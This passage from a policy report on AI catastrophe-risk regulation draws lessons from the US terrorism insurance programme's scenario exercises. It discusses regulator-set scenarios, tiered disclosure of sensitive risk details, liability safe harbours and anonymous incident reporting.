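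They concede that scale is a harder problem. An AI catastrophe could be global, and one disaster could set off others. Losses can exceed even the terrorism programme's limit. The programme caps combined payments by insurers and the government at $100 billion a year, but one scenario, an attack on nuclear power plants with a large release of radiation, came to more than $240 billion. Insurers also count only what their policies cover. In an epidemic, much of the harm would be deaths and lost income that no commercial property policy pays for, so the insurers' total could be a small fraction of the full harm.

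Carpenter and colleagues also expect the exercise to calm exaggerated fears, because underwriters would give little weight to the least plausible catastrophes. The current data call gives insurers no chance to do this, because the Treasury tells them to assume that the attack has happened. To calm fears, a government would also have to ask for probabilities, as Carpenter and colleagues proposed in their earlier paper, and that would bring back the problem of having too little data to estimate them.

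The terrorism programme is due to expire at the end of 2027. As of September 2026, both chambers of Congress had passed seven-year extensions but still had to settle the differences between them (Rosanes, 2026, *Senate passes TRIA extension as House-Senate differences await resolution*).

### When the regulator chooses the scenarios

The biggest advantage of official scenarios is that everybody answers the same question. The Treasury can add up the insurers' estimates because they are all about the same plane and cloud provider. An AI regulator could ask five developers how quickly they would notice criminals using their models to attack hospitals. If four answered "within hours" and the fifth "within a week", the regulator would know which company to visit first, even though none of the answers included a probability. The fifth company also couldn't have avoided the question by leaving that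 scenario off its list.

Regulators know less about a model than its developer does, so their scenarios may be a year behind what the model can do, or miss its most unusual abilities. A developer that knows the scenarios beforehand can also prepare for them and neglect everything else. The regulator would then learn only that the developer had prepared for those scenarios.

Changing the scenario every year, as the Treasury does, makes this harder. It also makes the results useless for measuring trends. Losses in the Treasury's scenarios rose almost tenfold between 2025 and 2026 because the Treasury had invented a different attack, and terrorism could have become less dangerous over the same year. A regulator who wanted to track the risk could keep one scenario the same each year and replace the others.

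She would still need the developers' own scenarios to cover what she hadn't thought of, and an estimate of the overall risk to compare with a limit. The EU's Code could accommodate this with little change, because signatories already have to write scenarios for each risk. Officials could add a few that every signatory had to answer.

### Who should see the details

If a regulator asks for scenarios, a developer may have to describe how somebody could use a model to make a pathogen, including the hardest step and the weakest safeguard. That description would also be useful to a terrorist. A terrorist would learn almost nothing from an overall level such as "low" or "0.01% a year", but the public couldn't check it.

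The experts at the 2026 workshop on AI risk modelling favoured tiered disclosure, in which different readers receive different amounts of detail. Jackson and colleagues report support for sharing general findings widely while keeping detailed scenarios and figures for trusted technical bodies. What each body received could depend on its legal powers and its security clearance. For an epidemic scenario, the tiers might look like this:

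| Reader | What the developer discloses (invented) |
|---|---|
| The public | A chance of 0.001% to 0.1% a year, based on weak knowledge, and a general description of the safeguards |
| The regulator | The steps in the scenario, with a probability and reasons for each |
| Evaluators with security clearance | The test questions, the model's answers and known ways around the safeguards |

California already lets companies redact the frameworks they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity and national security, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains. Companies also send their assessments of internal use to officials in confidence. Secrecy is easier to justify if someone outside the company can see the withheld information, but officials receive only a summary of those assessments, so they may not know much more than the public does.

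Tiered disclosure also reduces the number of people who can find mistakes. The reviewers of Rasmussen's reactor study found the error about the Browns Ferry valves because the calculation was in a published appendix. If only a few cleared officials could have read it, the error might have lasted much longer. A regulator could partly make up for this by giving the full assessment to two separate teams and publishing whether each agreed with the overall risk level.

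It is not always clear which details are dangerous. The workshop's participants thought that the structure of a risk model would often be more useful to share than its exact figures, which can be more sensitive and apply less well elsewhere. This makes sense for ransomware, since criminals already know the usual steps. For a biological weapon, the order of the steps could be the secret, and an attacker would learn comparatively little from the probability of each step. So the boundaries between tiers would have to differ by type of risk.

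Developers may also keep scenarios from officials to limit their legal liability. Suppose a company reports in March that criminals could use its model to shut down hospitals, and expects to have a safeguard ready in June. If an attack happens in May, the victims' lawyers can use the report to prove that the company knew of the risk. The company would be in a better legal position if it had never written the scenario down. The workshop's participants therefore suggested safe harbours, which would protect people who report a risk in good faith before they have reduced it.

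A generous safe harbour would let a company report every danger it could think of, go on selling the model and claim protection whenever something went wrong. Lawmakers could limit this by protecting the report but not the company's later conduct, or by ending the protection after, say, 90 days. Even then, victims might lose the best evidence that the company had been careless. Jackson and colleagues recommend safe harbours but say more research is needed on how to design them.

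Some participants preferred to send reports to an independent body instead of a regulator. They cited NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, which they described as a response to companies' reluctance to share data directly with regulators. An AI version could collect scenarios and near misses from every developer and warn the others without naming the source. This would work well for dangers that many models share, but would be much less useful when one company had unusually weak safeguards, because a regulator can't make a company fix its safeguards without knowing which company it is.
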